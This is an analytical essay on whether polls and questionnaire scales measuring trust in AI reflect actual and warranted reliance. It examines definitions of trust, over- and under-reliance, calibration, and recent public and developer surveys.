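# Whether survey measures of trust in AI track warranted reliance

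## Trust, reliance and when reliance is warranted

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly, the attitude that an AI system will do what a person needs of it. To measure it, pollsters ask a sample of the public how much, or how often, they trust AI, and publish the percentages. Researchers who study people working with machines instead observe whether someone follows a machine's output, and ask whether doing so was a good idea. Poll answers and observed choices can differ, and it is easy to mistake one for evidence of the other.

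Suppose an analyst honestly tells a pollster that she rarely trusts AI. Later that day, with a report due in an hour, she asks a chatbot for the size of the Danish furniture market and pastes the figure into her report unchecked. Her answer to the pollster was *stated trust*, a person's own report of an attitude. Pasting the figure was *reliance*, which means acting on an AI system's output. Neither shows whether she should have used the figure unchecked. That depends on how often the chatbot gets figures of this kind right (its *reliability* on the task), whether she could have found a better figure herself, what happens if this one is wrong, and how long a check would take. Reliance that these considerations justify is *warranted*, or appropriate.

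### The attitude and the act

Two definitions of trust dominate the research, and they differ in how closely they tie trust to action. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They deliberately left behaviour out of the definition, writing that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If trust meant use, that operator would count as distrustful.

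The older definition comes from research on organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. Someone can be willing to take a risk without taking it. People can also behave as if they trust someone when they do not. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm, or because he has nobody else to work with. The analyst may be in the same position if an editor checks every figure, or if there is only an hour left and no other source. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, allow that a person may likewise have little trust in an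 AI system and have to rely on it anyway.

The paper *Trust Us* combines the two definitions by treating the attitude Lee and See describe as an input to the willingness Mayer and colleagues describe. A person weighs the attitude against the risk they perceive, then forms an intention to act or hold back. On this account, the analyst's low opinion of chatbots may be enough for her to rely on one for a figure that hardly matters, but not for one on which a loan depends. A pollster who asks about AI in general specifies neither the task nor the risk.

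Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a trustee whom the truster sees as acting with a will of its own, and whether a chatbot qualifies is debatable. Lee and See's definition has no such condition, so it applies more easily to software.

### What makes trust or reliance warranted

Neither definition implies that more trust is better. In the 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called more trust "a stupid aim" and proposed aiming for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff misplaced their trust. Mistrust can be just as misplaced. In the 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill gave the example of parents who refused the measles vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease.

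Her objection to polls follows from this. Asked whether they trust primary school teachers, most people would sensibly reply "To do what?" O'Neill would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read and would not let her drive the school minibus. In a British poll from 2007 that she cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures describe attitudes to two types of professional. They give a patient no help in judging a particular doctor, and they are no evidence that doctors in fact tell the truth, since large numbers of people can be wrong together. (O'Neill's own reading of the trend has moved: in 2009 she took polls to show falling trust, and by 2013 she saw little evidence of a fall. The argument needs neither.)

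This seems a decisive argument against inferring reliability from popularity. It is a weaker argument against the claim that polls predict behaviour. People might well act on crude general attitudes, even if that would be unwise, and only observation can show whether they do.

O'Neill leaves open what connects well-placed trust to the thing trusted. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the connection has to be causal. In their account, a person always trusts an AI system to keep a specific "contract", such as classifying correctly or not discriminating by race. The system is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping that contract, and trust is warranted if this capability causes the trust. They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. This user will often be right, because well-funded developers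 tend to produce both good interfaces and good models. But if someone made the model worse and left the interface alone, the user's trust would not change, so it was unwarranted all along. Researchers can use the same idea as a test by measuring trust, secretly making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted.

A person can therefore hold unwarranted trust in an excellent system and never be harmed by it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. The causal test is still useful, because trust that matches a system's quality only by luck can stop matching it when the model changes.

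Whether reliance is warranted depends partly on how long a check takes and how much harm an error would do, so it can change while the analyst's trust and the chatbot's reliability stay the same. Suppose the chatbot is right about market sizes 95% of the time and checking a figure takes her twenty minutes. If the report is an internal draft, and a wrong figure would take ten minutes to correct later, skipping the check saves twenty minutes and loses half a minute on average (5% of ten minutes), so pasting the figure unchecked is warranted. If the report is a share prospectus, and a wrong figure would take up a hundred hours of lawyers' time, skipping the check loses five hours on average, and pasting is reckless.

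An observer who sees only the pasting therefore cannot tell whether it was sensible. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) states the general rule that nobody can infer well-calibrated reliance from use or acceptance without evidence of how trustworthy the system is. The rule also applies to refusal. Some people turn AI down on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity, and an accuracy figure does not show that they are mistaken.

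### Four outcomes

A single AI output is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) gives the usual names for the two possible errors, accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one.

| | The AI output is right | The AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person accepts it** | Correct reliance | Over-reliance |
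| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance | Correct rejection |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and so to repeat its errors. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice more than its record justifies, typically after seeing it err. Both are older than chatbots. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

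The table leaves out what the person would have done alone. If the analyst already had the same figure in mind, her accepting it doesn't show whether the chatbot influenced her. Experimenters therefore have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. This is called the two-step protocol. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence.

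It can be hard to tell whether people rely on AI too much or too little. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that people assisted by AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet when researchers sort the errors, they find that most come from people accepting wrong outputs, which suggests that they follow it too much.

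A person can make more errors from over-reliance than from under-reliance and still do better by accepting every answer an AI system gives. In a hypothetical example, the system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person accepts 70 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, and reverses the rest. She ends with 75 correct answers (the 70, plus 5 wrong ones that she reversed) and 25 errors, 15 from over-reliance and 10 from under-reliance. She would have scored 80 if she had accepted every answer.

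People often learn that an AI's output was wrong only after they have made their decision. Someone who sensibly follows a system that is right nine times in ten will therefore "over-rely" on it the one time it is wrong, without any lapse of judgment. Guo and colleagues would instead say that a person over-relies if, when they and the AI disagree, they side with the AI more often than a perfectly rational decision-maker would. The term still conventionally refers to single cases of following wrong output, and that usage is workable as long as readers don't assume each case was a blunder.

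### Being right on average and being right about the case

People can judge an AI system accurately in two ways. *Calibration* means that their estimate of the system's average reliability matches its actual average reliability. *Discrimination* means that they distinguish its correct outputs from its incorrect ones in individual cases, and rely on only the correct ones.

Suppose again that a chatbot gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. Ana believes it is right 80% of the time, so her calibration is perfect. But she cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and she accepts 80 of the 100 answers at random. Ben underestimates the chatbot's reliability, putting it at 70%, but he knows the subject and rejects all 20 wrong answers along with 10 right ones.

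| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Believed reliability (true value 80%) | 80% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 0 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 10 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 20 |
| Final answers correct | 68 | 90 |

Ana does worse than if she had accepted every answer. She can use the average to judge whether the chatbot is worth using, but not to decide which answers to doubt. Ben, whom a pollster would record as less trusting than Ana, does far better.

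Jacovi and colleagues extend this point with a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time. If a loan officer learns that the model does well on one group of applicants and badly on another, she can use it for the first group and ignore it for the second, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. Lee and See have a related notion, *functional specificity*, for trust that follows the separate abilities of a system. A single poll answer about "AI" has almost no functional specificity.

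Ben's perfect record against wrong answers is unrealistic, since even AI models' own confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones only moderately well. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects results on factual questions, measured by the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1, and the models mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one illustration, a model with well-calibrated confidence must still discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%.

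Readers who know the subject may do better than that, but others have little to go on except the wording, which can mislead them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's explanation of its answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people tended to overestimate accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so length had the same effect as the polished interface in Jacovi and colleagues' example. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved in both calibration and discrimination. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are long out of date, and the size of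 the overestimate may be too. There is less reason to expect newer models to have removed the effect of length, because it comes from how readers judge explanations.

The analyst's answer at lunch and her shortcut at four o'clock raise two questions for any survey of trust in AI. The first is whether stated trust predicts reliance, so that someone who had told the pollster she trusts AI would have pasted more figures or checked fewer. The second is whether either stated trust or reliance tracks what is warranted, rising where the system is reliable and a mistake does little harm, and falling otherwise.

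## What polls about trusting AI's answers ask and what they have found

Polls support headlines from 2025 and 2026 that said people were using AI more, but they give much weaker evidence that people trust its answers less. Americans' reported trust in those answers barely changed in the year to March 2026. Software developers' trust seemed to fall steeply in 2025, but much of the drop may come from a change in who answered the question. The clearest decline is in Americans' opinion of AI in general, which can worsen even if they still believe most of what a chatbot tells them.

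### The American public

Quinnipiac University (2026) has twice asked American adults how often they think they "can trust the information generated by AI". Respondents choose from four answers, none of them neutral.

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |
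| Don't know or no answer | 4% | 4% |

The March figures come from telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23, 2026. The share who trust AI's information most or almost all of the time went from 22% to 21%. Quinnipiac University's accompanying press release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), correctly describes this as "largely unchanged". The headline of The Decoder's article on the poll, *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, is wrong about trust, although the article gives the correct figures and describes them as "virtually unchanged".

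The poll's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for shares near 50% and about 2.7 for shares near 20%. If the April 2025 poll was about as large, the margin on a change between the two polls is √(2.7² + 2.7²), or roughly 4 points. A measured fall of 1 point is therefore compatible with anything from a true fall of 5 points to a true rise of 3. Quinnipiac's data are no evidence of a fall, though they do not rule out a small one. The 3-point rise in "hardly ever" could also be due to chance.

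Quinnipiac asks how often people can trust "information generated by AI", which is closer to a question about reliability than most poll questions about trust. But the phrase could mean a chatbot's answer, a summary at the top of a search page or a fake video. In the same poll, 28% of adults said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it. Someone fooled this way might well answer "hardly ever" and still think chatbots are usually right about cooking times. The answers also don't correspond to percentages, so a person who thinks AI is right 60% of the time could reasonably pick "most of the time" or "only some of the time".

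Use of AI grew over the same period. The share of adults who had used it to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%. The share who had used it to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%, and the share who had used it to create images rose from 16% to 24%. The share who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, though Quinnipiac changed some of the activities on its list between the two polls, which may have affected what respondents remembered.

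At least 30% of adults have used AI for research without saying that they can trust it most of the time, since 51% have used it for research and only 21% say they can trust it that often. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, called this gap between use and trust a striking "contradiction", but these adults may not be contradicting themselves. The question about use covers anything a person has ever done with AI, even once, and someone who asks a chatbot where to start reading and then reads the originals does not have to trust it very much.

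NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has also polled Americans on AI use and trust, but its results cannot show whether trust is falling. It asked about use in April, August and November 2025, but about trust in AI's information only in November (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre NORC runs with the Associated Press, found that daily chatbot use rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and use of AI-powered search results from 7% to 15%. The search figure is probably too low, because search engines now show AI summaries to people who did not ask for them, and some of those people may not think of this as using AI.

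### Software developers

Much of the case for falling trust comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that runs a large survey every year. For Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), the company asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their development work. Of the 37,302 who answered, 2.7% highly trusted it and 40.3% somewhat trusted it, which makes 43%. Another 27% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 30% distrusted it. (Stack Overflow usually gives this last figure as 31%, apparently by adding two numbers it had already rounded.)

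The next survey ran from May 29 to June 23, 2025 and drew 49,009 responses. Stack Overflow's press release *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reported that distrust had risen to 46%. The "all time" in the title goes back only to 2023, when Stack Overflow began asking about AI tools.

Two figures for developers' trust in AI's accuracy in 2025 are in circulation, 33% and 29%. *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy* (Waters, 2026) gives both, the second as a fall from 40%. That fall comes from a Stack Overflow blog post, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The 33% combines developers who chose "somewhat trust" with those who chose "highly trust". The 29% seems to count only "somewhat trust", since 40% was the share who chose that answer in 2024, when the two answers together came to 43%. In 2025, 3% of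 developers chose "highly trust", which leaves about 30% for "somewhat trust", or 29% depending on rounding.

So the 29% very probably leaves out the people who trust AI most. The fall is about the same on either count, from 43% to 33% or from 40% to 29%. Comparing the 43% with the 29% would exaggerate the fall.

Who answered the trust question matters more. In 2024, 60,907 people told Stack Overflow whether they used AI tools, and 61.8% (about 37,600) said they did. Almost exactly that number answered the question about trust, so Stack Overflow evidently asked only AI users. If it also asked non-users in 2025, the two surveys describe different groups.

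Another Stack Overflow question, about how favourably people view AI tools, gives some reason to suspect this. In 2024, the number of people who answered it matched the number who used AI or planned to, and only 6% of them viewed the tools unfavourably. In 2025, 20% did, the kind of jump we would expect if people who reject AI had started to answer.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents used AI tools in 2025. Suppose these users answered as users had in 2024, and the other 21% all distrusted AI.

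| | 2024, published | 2025, published | 2025, if no user had changed their mind and all non-users distrusted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43% | 33% | 34% |
| Neither | 27% | 21% | 21% |
| Distrust | 30% | 46% | 45% |

(The published 21% for 2025 is the share left after subtracting trust and distrust.) The hypothetical survey's results are almost the same as the real ones. For people learning to code, the same calculation gives a fall from 49% to 36%, and the published figure is 37%. Assuming that every non-user distrusts AI is extreme. Some would surely have chosen the neutral answer, so trust may really have fallen among users too. But until someone establishes who answered in 2025, the ten-point drop is weak evidence that people who use AI came to trust it less. This should be easy to settle, since Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers and anyone can compare AI users across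 the two surveys.

The 2024 survey already had a neutral option, and more people chose it than in 2025. This contradicts another caveat from the company, which wrote in its 2026 look back that the 2025 survey had introduced the option and that this had redistributed the answers.

Even a comparison restricted to users would describe only those who chose to respond. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that participation is voluntary and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A change in the mix of countries alone could change the result. In 2025, 56% of developers in India trusted AI tools, against 22% in Germany. If Indians had made up ten more percentage points of the sample and Germans ten fewer, overall trust would have been 3.4 points higher without anyone changing their mind.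 Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells companies what it calls human-verified knowledge, and in its 2025 post it presented developers' doubts about AI as support for that business.

### The 2026 developer survey

In October 2026, Stack Overflow reported in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI's outputs, up from 31% the year before.

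These numbers are not comparable because Stack Overflow had rewritten the question to ask about "the output from AI tools or AI agents", without mentioning accuracy. It had also replaced the "highly trust" to "highly distrust" scale with a set of descriptions. The survey received 30,903 responses, and 14,304 people answered this question.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
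| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the first four rows. Nearly half of all respondents said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, and a developer who ticked "somewhat distrust" in 2025 could have picked that answer a year later without changing their opinion. Counting only the 23% who trust AI for "many tasks" would instead show a fall from 33%, but neither comparison is evidence of a trend.

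The 31% is also odd because it matches neither of the published trust figures for 2025. Stack Overflow reported 31% for *distrust* in 2024, so a mix-up is plausible.

Taken by itself, the new question is better than the old one. Whether reliance is warranted depends partly on the stakes and on how much effort checking takes, and the 2026 answer choices mention both. But respondents can pick only one, so a developer who uses AI freely for low-risk work and checks everything else has to choose which of these habits to report.

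Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) also reports that 62% of respondents viewed AI tools in general favourably, compared with 60% in 2025 and 72% in 2024. Among daily users, the 2026 figure was 71%. The slight rise since 2025 means little, because the answer "favorable" had become "somewhat favorable", which is easier for a lukewarm person to choose.

### What wording does to opinions of AI in general

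*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent American polls about AI in general, from Pew Research Center, Gallup with Bentley University, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Each pollster asked a different question.

| Pollster | Adults | Dates in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 3,488 | June 22–28 | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, 37% in the middle |
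| Gallup and Bentley | 3,270 | May 4–11 | 9% positive, with a middle answer available |
| Quinnipiac | 1,397 | March 19–23 | 55% expect more harm than good in their daily lives, 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg | 1,320 | June 16–July 19 | More negative than positive |
| Ipsos | 2,545 | October 9–13 | 17% "extremely bad" for society, 2% "extremely good" |

Roser's main finding is that negative views outnumber positive ones in every poll. The size of the gap depends heavily on the question. In Pew's poll, which offered a middle answer, 52% of answers were negative and 9% were positive. In Quinnipiac's, which had no middle answer, 55% were negative and 34% were positive. Since the negative shares are nearly the same, it looks as if most people who choose a middle answer would otherwise have given a mildly positive one.

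That is only a guess, because Pew asked about feelings and Quinnipiac about expected effects. To isolate the middle answer's effect, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the sample and compare the halves. But the effect is probably large enough that trust levels can't be compared across surveys. Quinnipiac's trust question has no neutral answer, while Stack Overflow's offered one in 2024 and more than a quarter of developers chose it. So the trust figures of 21% for the public and 33% for developers don't show that developers trust AI more.

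Responses also vary with the subject of the question, even when the answer options stay the same. Quinnipiac asked the same people whether AI would do more harm or more good in three areas. They split almost evenly on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. The split was 55% to 34% for daily life and 64% to 27% for education.

Roser used only polls that recruit their respondents at random, because polls of volunteers can be misleading. In one online poll of volunteers, a fifth of the under-30s in the United States agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth. Pew later put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and the share was 3%. Roser's rule would also exclude Stack Overflow's surveys, which don't recruit at random.

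Opinion of AI in general has clearly worsened. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, with a slightly different introduction, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about two to one. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Much of that increase came from people who previously had no opinion, since the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points. The share who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%. Trust in AI's information stayed the same between these two polls, but it should have fallen too if it were just a result of people's general opinion of AI.

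Groups that are more concerned about AI can also trust its answers more. Of the Americans who say they know a great deal about AI, 50% are very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who say they know hardly anything. Yet 25% of the first group trust AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 12% of the second. Treating concern about AI as distrust of its answers would wrongly suggest that the first group trusts them less. What people are concerned about, including the companies that build AI and the governments that regulate it, is a separate subject.

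### What the polls record about use

To measure use, nearly all of these polls ask whether people use AI, how often, or for what. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 results aren't directly comparable, because that year's question asked about AI "in your role at work" and had people tick the kinds of tools they use. Among developers who use coding assistants or agents, 73% now do so daily.

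None of this measures reliance in the sense that matters here. A developer who asks AI for code forty times a day and throws most of it away counts as a daily user, and so does one who ships all of it unread. The analyst who pasted a market figure into her report would count in Quinnipiac's results as someone who has used AI for research and, on a separate question, as someone who hardly ever trusts it. The pollsters would not learn whether the figure was right, whether she checked it, or what she did with it.

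Survey questions about AI's mistakes capture only the mistakes people notice. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of developers named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a problem they run into. That figure doesn't show how many of the solutions were wrong, and it leaves out the errors nobody noticed, which matter most for over-reliance.

Quinnipiac came closest to asking about warranted reliance. It asked people whether they would rather rely on an AI tool, a human, or both to read medical scans if the AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose both. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little Americans trust AI, but a person who fully accepted that the AI was more accurate could still want both, reasonably guessing that two readers catch more than one does. That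 guess may be wrong, because people helped by AI often do worse than the AI alone, as Guo and colleagues point out. The pollsters gave no accuracy figure for the combination, so the 81% could reflect distrust of the AI or a mistaken belief about how well people work with it.

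## The view that stated trust is a usable guide to reliance

Stated trust can be a usable guide to reliance even if the two are different things, as long as people who report more trust in a system tend to rely on it more, and report less trust when the system gets worse. There is good evidence that, in questionnaires about a specific system, stated trust falls when the system is visibly worse and predicts whether people say they *would* rely on it. This evidence gives much less support to polls about AI in general.

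### From information to reliance

The theory behind this view comes from Lee and See's 2004 review. They borrowed a chain from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour, and treated trust as the attitude. For the analyst who pasted a market figure into her report, the steps would go roughly like this:

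1. She picks up information about the chatbot from its answers, its interface and what colleagues say about it. This can concern how well it performs, how it works or what its designers made it for.
2. From this she forms beliefs, for example that it usually gets market sizes right.
3. Her beliefs feed her trust. She may reason about the chatbot's record, or treat it like a reference book because it writes like one, but Lee and See think feeling has the strongest pull.
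4. Her trust combines with her workload, the effort of using the chatbot, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own ability. Together they produce an intention to use the figure or not.
5. She acts on that intention unless something gets in the way, such as a lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system.

What happens next gives her new information, and the cycle starts again.

Self-confidence matters a great deal at the fourth step. When Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated process plant, operators with high self-confidence and little trust in the automatic controller tended to take manual control, while those with little self-confidence were more inclined to leave things to the controller. Workload matters too. In other experiments, people doing several jobs at once missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to watch the automation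 caught nearly all of them. The analyst's deadline could therefore change what she does without changing her trust. A defender can accept this, since a researcher who also measures workload and self-confidence can allow for them.

The most impressive figure supporting this view also comes from Lee and Moray, who fitted an equation to changes in operators' trust and reliance over time. It accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in overall patterns of reliance, which is a very close fit for a psychological theory. But trust and reliance both tend to persist, so part of the fit presumably comes from operators carrying on as they were. We shouldn't expect a single trust rating from a survey to predict reliance nearly as well.

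The cycle also makes correlations between trust and reliance harder to interpret. An operator who distrusts a controller leaves it off and never sees it work. A small difference in trust at the start can leave one operator using the controller all the time and another not using it at all. This would make an early trust question surprisingly informative. But people who rely on a system may also report more trust because they have used it, rather than using it because they trusted it.

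### How researchers build a trust scale

Pollsters usually ask one question about trust. Researchers prefer a trust scale, which combines ratings of several statements so that the wording of any one matters less. The most widely used is the 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

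Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, explain where the statements came from. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped them assemble 96 words connected with trust. They had 120 people rate how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, and kept 30 of the words with the strongest ratings. Another 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of these words. The researchers then used a statistical method to group similar words, and wrote a statement for each group. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". "Friendship" and "love" were in the group that became "The system is reliable", which suggests how much judgment this last step took.

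None of this shows that the scale works, because nobody had yet used it to rate a machine. Jian and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed making a system worse to see whether people both rely on it less and rate it lower. A George Mason University expert review (2025) found that the original paper met 6 of 13 criteria for a well-constructed scale. Among other things, the paper didn't define trust or test the scale's *validity*, which is whether it measures what its makers intend.

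Researchers can't observe trust directly, so they test a scale's validity by checking whether its scores rise and fall with things that ought to affect trust, correlate with related attitudes, and predict what trust is supposed to lead to. They also check that the scale doesn't push answers in one direction. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined the 12-item scale for this bias in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* and found that its ratings skewed positive. A constant skew would barely affect a comparison of two systems, but it would make a claim like "most users trust this system" hard to defend if the claim rested on an average just above the midpoint.

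### Trust and distrust

Seven of the 12 statements are about trust and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposites because the words people tied closely to trust were the ones they tied least to distrust, with a correlation of about −0.95. Because this correlation is between words, it shows that "betray" is a distrustful word and "honesty" a trustful one, but it doesn't rule out that a person can both trust and distrust the same system.

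Researchers use factor analysis to test whether a single attitude lies behind all 12 answers. The method examines how answers correlate across many people. If there is a single attitude, someone who calls a system dependable should be about equally likely to deny that it is deceptive and to say that they can trust it. If the answers about deception and wariness correlate more closely with each other than with the rest, a model with two attitudes, or *factors*, will fit better.

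Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran this test in a preregistered study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. In the study, 1,485 people in the United States watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI did well in one video and badly in the other. The bad chatbot said that the sky is brown, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, people filled in the 12-item scale.

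| | One factor | Two factors | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | At least 0.95 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | At most 0.08 |
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | Below 0.06 |

A two-factor model clearly fit better than a one-factor model, though it still did not fit well on the third measure. People's trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so they shared about half their variance.

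Scharowski and colleagues concede that the wording might have produced the second factor. All five distrust statements are negative, and people who skim a questionnaire tend to misread negative statements. Their best counterargument is that the two scores relate differently to emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, and we would expect correlations of similar size if distrust were just the opposite of trust. I don't think this settles the question, because some people give high ratings to almost any statement, and that habit would produce the same pattern.

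Even so, it is safer to report separate scores for trust and distrust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the five distrust statements and average all 12. Anyone who gives the same answer to every statement then scores between 3.5 (for all 1s) and 4.5 (for all 7s). Someone new to chatbots, with no grounds for trust or distrust, can therefore get nearly the same score as someone who trusts a chatbot completely to write poems and distrusts it completely on scientific references. The second person may be relying on it appropriately. Stack Overflow's scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust" had the same problem, because both people could reasonably have picked the neutral answer.

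Newer scales divide trust further. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in China and the United States, using 1,546 responses to identify the factors and another 1,426 to confirm them. They found four factors: emotional trust, trust in the system's competence, trust in its benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. In Lee and See's model, perceived risk is separate from trust and combines with it at the fourth step. A researcher who includes perceived risk in a single trust score can't tell whether people avoid relying on a system because they think it is bad at the task or because they think the task is dangerous.

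### Three statements and the intention to rely

Trust scores fall when people see a system perform badly. In Scharowski and colleagues' study, the average trust score was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, while distrust was 2.31 for the good chatbot and 4.81 for the bad one. This is an easy test because people already know the answers to questions such as the colour of the sky. Users of real chatbots are more likely to have to tell 95% reliability from 85% on questions whose answers they don't know.

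McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, found similar effects with written scenarios. They had 270 Americans read about a self-driving car, a medical app or an assistant for choosing a mobile phone plan that performed either well or badly. In a second study, also with 270 people, they varied the system's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals. Across both studies, trust in the better and worse versions differed by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is a very large difference.

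Twelve statements are too many to put to someone repeatedly while they work, so McGrath and colleagues picked three: that the person feels confident in the assistant, finds it reliable and can trust it. They tested these in two further studies, with 182 and 180 new participants. People again rated the worse assistant lower, including when its fault was a lack of integrity, which none of the three statements mentions.

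The short scale also predicted intentions, which participants reported by rating statements such as "I would follow the system's recommendation". In the study that varied performance, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the short scale reported intentions about 0.75 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.83 for the full scale. These estimates control for age, gender, education, general trust in people and in machines, and which version of the assistant participants had read about.

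Some of the closeness between trust scores and stated intentions comes from how they were measured. A person who has just given a 6 to "I can trust the AI assistant" is unlikely to give a 2 to "I would follow the system's recommendation" a few seconds later. McGrath and colleagues also chose the three statements partly because responses to them correlated with intentions in the first two studies, though they rightly checked the result on new people.

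The bigger problem is that nobody in these four studies followed or rejected real advice. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always do what they intend, and they call for studies of actual behaviour. Lee and See's fifth step gives some reasons why. There may be others, since in at least one experiment people's ratings reflected how good an adviser was but their choices did not. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure competent AI use, Verí (2026) accordingly classes the 12-item and three-item scales as measures of a judgment that predicts willingness to rely. They are not direct evidence that a person can do a task correctly with AI.

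### Matching the question to the behaviour

Critics can also point out that attitudes in general have a poor record of predicting behaviour. Armitage and Christian recount that Corey used an established attitude scale in 1937 and found almost no correlation with behaviour (0.02). Fishbein and Ajzen's explanation for such results was that researchers often used a very general attitude to predict a very specific act. For example, a person's attitude to religion may not predict whether they go to church, because a devout person may have to work on Sundays.

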